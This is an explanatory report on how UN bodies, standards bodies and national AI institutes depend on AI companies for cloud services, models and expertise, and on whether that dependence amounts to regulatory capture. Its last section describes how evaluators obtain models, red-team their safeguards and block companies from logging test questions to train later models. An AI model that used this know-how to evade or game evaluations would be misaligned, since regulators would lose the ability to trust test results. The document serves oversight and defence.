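# Technical dependence of international organizations on the AI companies they might regulate

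## What technical dependence is and when it amounts to capture

An organization is technically dependent on a company when it needs the company's computing power, models, data or expertise to do its own job and has no ready substitute. In AI governance, the term applies to public and semi-public bodies that rely on AI companies for what they need to assess advanced AI or set rules for it. The most important of these companies are frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the most capable general models. Dependence is fairly easy to document because a contract, an access agreement or a staff list will usually show it. Regulatory capture is the more serious charge that an industry, through its own efforts, has steered a public body's decisions away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. A supply contract is not enough to prove capture.

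### The bodies and their powers

UN agencies and panels have the widest membership but the least direct power over companies. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics, but the Recommendation addresses governments and does not bind companies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of states, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence for all UN members, cannot compel developers to hand over documents. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, where the Panel released its preliminary report.

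Standards bodies write technical specifications by committee. ISO, IEC and ITU (a UN agency) write them for worldwide use, while CEN and CENELEC write them for Europe. Companies can normally ignore a standard, but harmonized standards, which the European bodies write at the European Commission's request, have legal effect. A product that meets one is legally presumed to conform with EU law. The committees that write these standards therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice, although they cannot inspect or fine anyone.

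National AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test advanced models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which launched AISI under its earlier name, described it as "not a regulator", gave it no responsibility for release decisions and said it would not certify any system as safe. Companies were to share information with it voluntarily. These institutes get models to test through agreements that developers choose to sign, and their influence comes from what they publish and whom they advise.

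Most of these bodies cannot regulate AI companies today, but a call by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has made it possible that they will. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop it within a year and to put credible, independent oversight in place. The AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), gives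 the same deadline. The day after the summit closed, he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies themselves. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes his comparison with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, whose makers the public trusts because governments held them to account.

The call creates no power by itself. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the states that would have to agree include the companies' home governments. Even if they agreed, the overseer would need access to the models and computing power to test them. Xinhua reports that participants at Bridgetown wanted shared regional pools of graphics processors because many countries lack even a basic level of computing power. The overseer would also need evidence, but in 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced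 systems took place inside the top companies, where no outsider could verify the results. It would also need people with technical expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to those who have the knowledge, and in AI those are the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer.

### Why dependence gives power

A short theory from sociology explains what such a supply does to the relation between the two parties. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to treating power as something a person or group simply has. He located it in the relation between two actors, A and B, and defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. His central equation is

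Pab = Dba

that is, the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. Two things fix that dependence. It rises with how much B cares about the goals that A can help or hinder, and it falls with B's chances of reaching those goals elsewhere, once one counts the cost of the alternatives.

An international organization that rents servers from an AI company can leave, because several firms rent out servers. Moving its systems takes money and time, and both count in Emerson's scheme. An institute that wants to test an unreleased model can get access only from the developer. The institute's relation with the developer is much more lopsided than the organization's relation with its server provider, even if the same company fills both roles and the server contract is worth far more money.

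Dependence also runs the other way, which gives a second equation, Pba = Dab. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A developer that wants to find out whether its model would help someone build a weapon therefore depends on the institute too. Companies also need customers, and President Macron of France told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should be conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security. Emerson called the difference between the two powers the power advantage. He gave no units for it and left exactly how the two variables combine to empirical research, so one can use the theory to predict which way dependence will move but not to measure it.

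The weaker side, B, can reduce A's advantage in several ways. B can come to want the goal less, or it can develop other sources, as the regional pools of processors would try to do. B can also increase the value A places on what B offers. Finally, B can cut off A's alternatives, typically by joining with the others A could turn to instead. For example, if every large market required the same independent test, a developer could not seek out a market with a more lenient one.

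Emerson distinguished these four operations from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values so that giving way hurts less, while the imbalance remains. An example would be an institute that asked to inspect a model's internal workings, was refused, and then decided that examining the outputs had been enough all along. An institute that had honestly changed its mind on technical grounds might also seem to fit, because the two look much alike from outside.

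Power in this sense is also hard to observe, because it is a potential that becomes visible only when the supplier demands something the public body does not want. A public body that has never quarrelled with its supplier may be free to act as it chooses, or it may never have tried anything the supplier would object to.

### From dependence to capture

The modern theory of capture began with the economist George Stigler's 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, although the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Industries seek subsidies and fixed prices, among other things, but he put the most emphasis on control over the entry of rivals. One of his cases was the weight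 limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railroad station, but only half that on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. The correlation suggests that interests shaped the rules, but it doesn't show what each group asked the states to do. The AI equivalent would be a licensing rule so expensive to satisfy that only the present leaders could comply.

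Later scholars found this too sweeping. Carpenter and Moss, the political scientist and historian who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), proposed a definition with three conditions, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full. Regulation must move away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, it must do so "consistently or repeatedly", and the cause must be "the intent and action of the industry itself". A single lenient decision does not meet the second condition. A regulator that is lenient because ministers told it to promote growth does not meet the third, unless the companies induced the ministers to do so. In their conclusion, Moss and Carpenter add that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", so a body may yield to industry on one matter but not on others.

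"The public interest" is the awkward term in the definition. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, and asking whether industry has pulled policy away from them. This test works better for some of the bodies discussed here than for others. One can compare a harmonized standard with the EU law behind it, but the British institute began with a policy paper rather than a statute, and Guterres's framework has no text yet.

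Two further theories concern how an industry gets its way without buying anyone. The first is information capture, which Wagner (2010) described in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. American administrative law does little to filter what participants submit to agencies, so they err on the side of sending too much, and the resulting decisions become, as Wagner wrote a year later, obscure to all but the best-informed insiders. An AI developer would be doing the same if it answered a safety inquiry with a hundred thousand pages of raw test logs. The second is cultural capture, which Engstrom (2013) summarizes as an industry somehow convincing regulators to think like it. James Kwak, writing on financial regulators in Carpenter and Moss's volume, identified three ways this happens: regulators lean toward the views of people they see as their own group, people in their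 social networks, and people whose status they look up to. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies these to AI. An official who accepts a risk estimate because it comes from the engineer who built the model, for example, is deferring to status.

### What experts report about AI companies

Wei and colleagues also tried to find out which of these routes AI companies use in the United States. They define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that industry influence brought about, and they say that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts at European and British think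 tanks. They contacted nobody who was then working with a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most at the time.

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Examples that interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies' voluntary safety policies set the starting point for rules |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying through trade associations |
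| Academic capture | 10 | Company funding and computing power shape research agendas |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of training data and publicize favorable uses |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to the people who build the systems |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, media events with company co-hosts |

Several of these channels depend on the supplies at issue here. Academics collaborate with companies because universities lack the computing power to study large models, and one interviewee thought this favored research useful to the owners of that computing power. Companies also help pay for technical staff in government. A former congressional staffer said that such expertise made offices somewhat less likely to attempt the most extreme forms of regulation. If so, the expertise affects decisions, though Wei and colleagues acknowledge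 that a milder rule may also be a better one.

The interviews fit the older theories unevenly. Stigler's worry about barriers to entry hardly came up. Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and the majority feared that rules would be too weak or absent. Only one raised Wagner's flood of information, while nine complained that companies withheld information. Nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak described in finance.

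Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that it had, and their method could not have shown it. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, which shows that those experts considered it important, but not how often it happens or whether it altered a rule. The sample was not random and included no one from the companies. The interviewees also disagreed about the public interest, naming 14 different goals when asked what AI regulation should aim for. The study is nearly three years old, predates the entry into force of any general-purpose AI rules in the United States, Britain or the EU, and covers only American policy. Wei and colleagues warn that capture in international institutions may look very different.

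*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, uses a broader notion of capture and a different kind of evidence. The researchers searched news articles published around large international AI events for methods of influence. They identified 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The result is a useful catalogue of what companies try, but press reports are weaker evidence of whether an attempt worked, and they overrepresent attempts that journalists could see.

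### A test for each supply

Since dependence and capture need different evidence, it helps to put the same three questions to every supply:

1. Who can withdraw it? This may be the company, or a home government that can forbid the company to serve someone.
2. What could replace it, how soon and at what cost?
3. Did a decision of the public body change because of it?

The first two questions come directly from Emerson and establish dependence. The third requires specific evidence, such as a finding that disappeared between draft and publication, a test the body dropped, or gentler treatment of its supplier than of other companies. A yes to the third question shows only influence. To count as capture, the change must also go against the public interest, happen repeatedly, and result from the industry's own efforts.

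Wei and colleagues transcribed their interviews with Whisper, a speech-recognition model made by OpenAI, one of the companies under discussion, but this did not make them dependent on OpenAI. The company had released Whisper for anyone to download, and the researchers used a private copy on the servers of RAND, the research organization that hosted the study. OpenAI could not take that copy back, and a typist could have done the work instead. The choice of software also seems unlikely to have changed a finding. An institute that tests an unreleased model through a login does depend on the developer, because the developer can close the login and nobody else has the model. That dependence does not establish whether the institute has ever softened a report to keep its access.

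## Cloud services and computing power supplied to international organizations

A chatbot for UN staff combines chips, cloud services, a model and an application, which different companies may control. The chips, usually graphics processors, do the calculations in a data center, where a cloud provider rents out computing time and storage. A model trained by an AI company runs on the rented machines, and staff use it through the application. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024), an inventory prepared for the High-level Committee on Management, describes a similar stack in which each layer depends on the one beneath it. Organizations can buy a finished application without dealing with the lower layers. They get access to most of the hardware through cloud providers, and training their own general model would be prohibitively expensive.

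### Where lock-in occurs

A customer is locked in when switching suppliers would be so expensive or difficult that even a better or cheaper rival isn't worth the move. Emerson counted such obstacles to using alternatives as part of dependence, and they take a different form at each layer.

| Layer | What ties the customer to a supplier | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Software tuned to one maker's processors | Another maker's chips, after rewriting and testing |
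| Data center | The price of buildings, power and hardware | The organization's own servers or another operator's site |
| Cloud | Data in the provider's formats; security and login tools that work best with its other products | Another cloud, or open-source software on other servers, after a migration |
| Model | Instructions, tests and document indexes built around one model | A rival's model, or one the organization can download |
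| Application | Staff training and habits, discounts, links to email and shared files | Another office suite, after retraining |

AnswerMate, a chatbot at the International Labour Organization's training center in Turin, answers staff questions about the center's internal rules. Software splits the rule documents into short pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the software finds the pieces closest in meaning and sends them with the question to a generative model, which writes the answer. The user can open the excerpts the model used.

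The center keeps its documents and can send the same excerpts to a different company's model. But the vectors that one conversion model produces do not work with another, so replacing that model means converting the whole collection again. Someone also has to rewrite the instructions and retest the answers. This is a modest job for one center's internal rules, but it would be a large project for an agency with decades of case files in several languages.

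Cloud providers have made it easier to switch models, although this can tie customers more closely to the cloud. Hugh Milward, Microsoft's vice-president of corporate affairs in Britain, told members of parliament in February 2026 that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, offers more than 10,000 AI services from hundreds of providers (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Azure customers can switch from one model company to another without moving any data, which gives them less reason to leave Azure and strengthens Microsoft's position whichever models customers choose.

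Some lock-in happens without a purchasing decision. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, draws on 70 interviews across the humanitarian, public, academic and private sectors. Coppi found that AI mostly enters aid organizations through updates and add-ons to software they already have. Under their buying rules, these organizations compare prices for a fixed product at one moment, so nobody has to approve an AI feature that arrives in a later update. The organizations were slow to adopt AI formally, even as individual staff increasingly used it.

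### What the UN system uses and who supplies it

The Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN organizations, catalogued 716 AI projects with data up to August 2024. Of these, 363 were practical applications and the rest were activities such as research, training and policy work. Nearly half of the applications process text. The UN human rights office, for example, uses AI to gather public reports of attacks on human rights defenders. Among the other applications, the World Food Programme uses satellite images to assess disasters, and the refugee agency UNHCR has tried to predict from numerical data where displaced people will move. Of the 716 projects, 244 involved generative AI, including 64 chatbots.

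The Board classed 325 of the 363 applications as mostly custom-made and the other 38 as mostly commercial products. This classification covers only the application itself, which can still depend on outside companies. A custom chatbot, for example, usually calls a model that someone else trained, on machines that someone else owns. The dependence is much weaker where an organization uses older methods. The body that monitors the nuclear test ban detects suspected explosions with neural networks and other machine-learning techniques that any competent team can build from published work, so no company can withdraw them.

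Only 173 of the applications came with information on tools or vendors. Azure was mentioned most often, with 64 mentions, followed by other Microsoft products (44), OpenAI and Google (30 each), Amazon Web Services (20) and Google's cloud (16). One project can list several products, so these counts are not market shares, and they don't measure spending. The Board also says they are not fully representative. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, so a project that listed only Azure may have used an OpenAI model too. The figures are good evidence that Microsoft's cloud is widespread in UN projects, but not of how hard it would be for any one agency to stop using it.

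*United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a separate inventory by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, counted 729 projects, up from 406 a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from wider reporting, since six of the 53 contributing UN bodies were reporting for the first time.

No inspector has yet provided the missing information on contracts and costs. The UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Report of the Joint Inspection Unit for 2025* (2026) lists six reviews completed that year by this external oversight body, none of them about AI. The unit's 2026 program includes reviews of digital transformation and of shared services such as information technology. A review that recorded contract lengths, renewal prices and the cost of moving data would show more about dependence than another count of projects.

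### Microsoft's pledge to the UN80 reform

Guterres launched the UN80 reform to make the UN system cheaper and more efficient. After member states agreed on a package of financial and efficiency measures in December 2025, Microsoft announced its support in *A renewed commitment to strengthening the United Nations for its next era*. The company promised a "multi-million-dollar" innovation fund, which other companies can join, for projects where AI and digital technology could speed up the reform. It also offered the UN discounted prices through June 2027, and free training and credentials in digital and AI skills for all UN staff. The consulting firm EY joined as the first partner. Microsoft did not disclose the size of the fund or the discount.

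The case for accepting the discount is mostly financial. *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* (Smith, 2026) reported that agencies were expanding their use of AI as their budgets were cut. Many of them already run on Microsoft products, so refusing the discount would leave them just as dependent and paying more. The tools can also be useful in the field. Microsoft says that its AI for Good Lab and its subsidiary GitHub helped UNHCR modernize the mapping of the Kakuma refugee camp in Kenya, where more than 300,000 displaced people live. The published pledge also includes no conditions on AI policy.

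The case against is that leaving Microsoft will cost more after June 2027 than it does today. By then the special price will have run out, and agencies may have trained their staff on Microsoft's tools and built new systems around them. That gives the company a stronger position when it sets the next price. Even good training adds to this, because it makes Microsoft's products the familiar choice, though it doesn't require anyone to buy them. Microsoft engineers had already taught UN staff how to write instructions for AI models, in a webinar with the Secretary-General's office, and the UN's staff college, the UNSSC, has developed an AI toolkit for all UN personnel with the company's support.

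Digital Watch's *How Microsoft is shaping UN reform through digital infrastructure* predicts that the pledge will raise questions about accountability, influence and long-term dependency, but it offers no evidence that Microsoft has used the arrangement to influence anything. A Joint Inspection Unit review of donor agreements in general supports the concern about accountability. It found that the governing bodies of UN organizations had limited information about the conditions their executive heads accepted. If the same is true of agreements with companies, the states that run an agency may not know what it has promised.

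Microsoft also has an interest in how governments regulate AI. Milward told the British committee that the company had written a draft AI bill and supported sensible regulation. Proposing a law is not improper, but a UN body that advises governments on AI rules may be judging proposals from the company that hosts its files.

The pledge seems worth taking for an agency that already uses Microsoft and cannot afford to switch, provided it plans for the end of the discount. It would need to budget at the full price from July 2027, keep its documents in open formats and estimate the cost of leaving before it builds anything new. An agency that treats the lower price as permanent will have less freedom later than if it had refused the pledge.

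None of these sources documents a UN body changing a policy position because of a purchase, a discount or a gift from a technology company. The nearest thing to an investigation is a planned Joint Inspection Unit review of earmarked funding, which will examine how conditions attached to money affect UN organizations' policy positions, but its description doesn't mention technology companies. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the inputs to advanced AI were concentrated in "a handful of firms in a handful of countries". This is some evidence of the panel's independence, but little evidence that the agencies using the discount are independent, because the panel is separate from them.

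### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave crimes. Its recent history shows what can happen to an international organization that relies on American technology when the American government turns against it, though the court is not a UN agency and has no role in regulating AI.

President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in an executive order of 6 February 2025. In May, the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft didn't respond to the reporter's request for comment.

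The company has since given more than one version of who cut off the account:

- In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the sanctioned official. It added that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. The wording leaves open who did the disconnecting.
- Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated that the company had not ended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. This is compatible with the loss of a single account.
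- Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relays a stronger denial, in which Microsoft argued that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.
- At the February 2026 hearing in London, Microsoft's evidence described the response to the sanction as the court's decision and not the company's. Microsoft later apologized to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, as Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* recounts. The correction returned to the formula of the Danish statement, although Microsoft still maintains that the court made the decisions about user access.

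Court staff and Microsoft agree that Khan lost his Microsoft account after the sanctions, and nobody has shown that the whole court lost service in 2025. Who closed the account remains in dispute. This matters less to the question of dependence than it may seem, because in either case the power to withdraw the service came from the US government. If Microsoft closed the account, it carried out its home government's policy against a customer. If the court closed it after months of talks with Microsoft, it did so because an American supplier could not safely serve its prosecutor.

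The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, and the court confirmed this, according to Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform*. OpenDesk combines at least nine open-source programs, according to The Stack, and its license lets anyone use and change the code. The German government wholly owns ZenDiS, the organization that maintains openDesk, according to DW. The court therefore relies on Germany for updates, but Germany can't take back the code the court already has.

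By September 2026 the International Criminal Court had stopped using Microsoft's software and switched to openDesk, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), a Dutch news agency report based on the Financial Times. Deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan described the court's preparations as a "buffer" against sanctions. They also included emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, and the court had paid staff months in advance. A day earlier, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) had reported that Microsoft had ended the relationship because of the US restrictions. The court had confirmed its plan to leave long before, so a planned departure is the more likely explanation, though Microsoft may also have withdrawn.

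Changing the office programs didn't end the court's exposure. In September, *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026), from another Russian outlet, CNews, reported that the court had decided to give up all systems from companies under US jurisdiction, which suggests that some were still running. Ten days later, CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had turned down work for the court for fear of US sanctions. The threat of sanctions can reduce the number of alternative suppliers as well as cut off the original one, which in Emerson's terms raises dependence in two ways.

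On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cripple the court's ability to operate (Xinhua, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026). *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that American businesses, including technology companies, had six months to end their ties with the court.

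Licenses that the Treasury issued the same day ease the position of technology companies. For 180 days, until early April 2027, a general license allows transactions needed to keep the court running. A separate license covers telecommunications and enterprise software, according to the notice copied in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, cites the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), reporting that the software license has no end date and lets American firms keep supplying, developing and maintaining the court's enterprise software. Sputnik says that Washington granted the exemption privately, but the Treasury's public notice listed it on the day of the sanctions.

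American companies can still sell software to the court, but only because the US government permits it. The license has no end date, but the Treasury can revoke it. Milward reassured the British committee that Microsoft's data centers in the country were "not on wheels" and would stay. The court's experience shows that this answers only part of the concern, because sanctions bind the company that runs the service. A customer can lose the right to use the servers even if they stay in the country.

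An AI overseer like the one Guterres proposed could face the same pressure if its findings displeased the government of a major supplier's home country. That would not be regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The US government imposed the sanctions because the court claimed jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Microsoft or any other company asked for them. The court said the sanctions would not deter it from carrying out its mandate.

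### Alternatives and the layers that stay dependent

The UN has a shared technology provider, the International Computing Centre (UNICC), which serves many of its agencies. Coppi reports that UNICC's AI Hub recently began to offer them several hosting options and a protected space for testing AI tools. UNICC also runs a project with UNHCR on a chatbot for personnel policy, intended for 13 organizations. Pooling demand this way gives the UN more bargaining power than 13 separate contracts would.

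An agency that uses UNICC gets its application, and perhaps its cloud hosting, from a provider within the UN system. How much this reduces its dependence on commercial companies is determined by where the service runs and who controls the model. UNICC can host a service on its own servers or on space rented from a commercial cloud, and if it rents, the agency still depends on the cloud company through UNICC. The chips come from commercial makers in either case. The agency also still depends on the model's supplier unless UNICC holds a copy that it can run itself, as it can with an open-weight model. Coppi considers development led by the organizations themselves, with open-source systems and trusted providers, the best way to reduce risk, but he doubts that most humanitarian groups can afford it in the short to medium term.

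In August 2026 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) announced a pilot to test an alternative to the major cloud companies, for use by governments and not in its own systems. Its partner is the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss-based organization whose technology spreads computing over a decentralized network. Sabin (2026), in *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants*, reports that UNDP planned to choose five countries within about a month, probably across Latin America, Africa and Asia. UNDP and DFINITY would help each country build and test an application for a problem it brought to them. One possible project would use AI to analyze medical scans from about 200,000 patients while the government kept control of the data. Robert Pasicko, who leads the work at UNDP, said that member states had grown worried about where their data was stored and about their reliance on American companies.

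If the pilot succeeds, it will replace the American cloud provider, but the governments will then depend on DFINITY's technology, which few others supply. They will still need to get chips from elsewhere, as well as models for most uses of generative AI. DFINITY's founder, Dominic Williams, warned that a foreign supplier could use a "kill switch" on a country's cloud. His warning describes the risk fairly, but it also promotes his own product. UNDP intends to judge the projects by criteria such as cost, ease of use and whether officials think the technology is worth expanding, and these should include the cost of leaving DFINITY.

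McNeil's general objection to projects of this kind is that a country can build data centers through its own companies and still rely on Nvidia's chips, cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon, and OpenAI's models. The UN's scientific panel also warned that countries relying on foreign AI might end up "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". McNeil argues that the proposed UN-facilitated Global AI Fund could repeat the problem if the dominant companies contribute their share in computing time, models and training. He is right that a country can remain dependent for some of these components, but partial independence still has value. A government that has its own chips can keep using them even if it can't buy new ones, whereas one that relies on a cloud provider could be cut off immediately.

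National AI institutes have the strongest alternative to commercial cloud services, because some of their governments own supercomputers. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national public computing program. The program's largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has more than 5,000 Nvidia processors in a system built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise. An institute that uses such a machine needs no commercial cloud for much of its work, and no AI company can see its tests or switch them off. It still depends on the two American firms for replacement parts and next-generation hardware, and on the US government's permission to export them. The AI models are the hardest part to replace, because an institute can run an open-weight model on a public supercomputer but can test an unreleased commercial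 model only if the developer grants access.

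## How national AI institutes obtain models to test

Anyone with an account can test a publicly released AI model, but an unreleased one has to come from its developer. AISI and CAISI get unreleased models through voluntary agreements, while the EU has given its regulator, the AI Office, a legal right to demand access. Both arrangements ran into difficulties in 2026, and the US government caused the most serious interruptions.

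### From agreement to publication

The process starts with an agreement between the institute and the company. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, as MeriTalk reports. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, states that the two older agreements had also been renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the renegotiated agreements "updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what two parties intend to do and usually carries no penalty for backing out.

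The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department. Its arrangements include a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, described on its website. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that giving it this power would take legislation.

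CAISI is formally in the same position as AISI, but an American company takes a bigger risk by refusing CAISI, because CAISI is part of the department that administers US export controls. In June 2026, an order from that department led Anthropic to take two models offline for every customer.

Once there is an agreement, the developer gives the testers access to the model. The simplest method is an application programming interface (API), which lets the testers' software send questions and receive answers while the model stays on the company's servers. NIST reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Safeguards make a model refuse certain requests, such as for help with a nerve agent. Testers who get only a refusal learn that the safeguard worked, but not how much the model knows, and a criminal who gets around the safeguard can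 use all of that knowledge.

To test a model's safeguards, an institute needs the model with all of them switched on. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, AISI, the US government and several private organizations tried to break its safeguards. Together with Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours on this, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

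NIST's announcement gives no minimum testing time. The nearest public figure is in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. It asks developers to give the US government up to 30 days with certain models before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models the order covers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

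The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer can offer less, and the order does not guarantee anything to foreign institutes. If a developer has a fixed launch date and the US government tests first, British testers get whatever time remains. The developer may then have to choose between delaying the launch and skipping the British test.

Confidentiality protects the company's trade secrets and keeps dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and officials from across the government can take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes and which consists of national security experts from several agencies. NIST describes the resulting improvements as voluntary, so a developer may release a model despite learning of a weakness. Still, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment tests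 with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

Institutes publish their results last, if at all. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced, unreleased models. The public cannot check a test of a model it does not know exists, and a classified result may stay secret even after the model goes on sale.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which could contribute to large-scale harm such as a chemical attack, a major cyberattack or a loss of human control.

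| Article | What it allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Requests for documents and information | To any provider of a general-purpose model |
| 92 | Evaluation of a model, with access to the model itself | When the information under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | Orders to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | After a finding of noncompliance or serious systemic risk |
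| 101 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For intentional or negligent breaches, including a refusal of access |

Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or access. But the official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page applies the same 3% limit to those refusals as to other breaches.

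The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out the steps of an evaluation. The AI Office first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about the company's internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then sends a request that includes its legal basis, purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. A panel of 60 outside scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert about a model.

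Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, is more specific. It lets the European Commission ask for the model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behavior), access to the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission may also demand every level of access that the company's own employees have, and set a minimum speed so that a slow connection does not ruin the tests.

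The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could read the test questions in its logs and train the next version to do well on them. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but has no veto.

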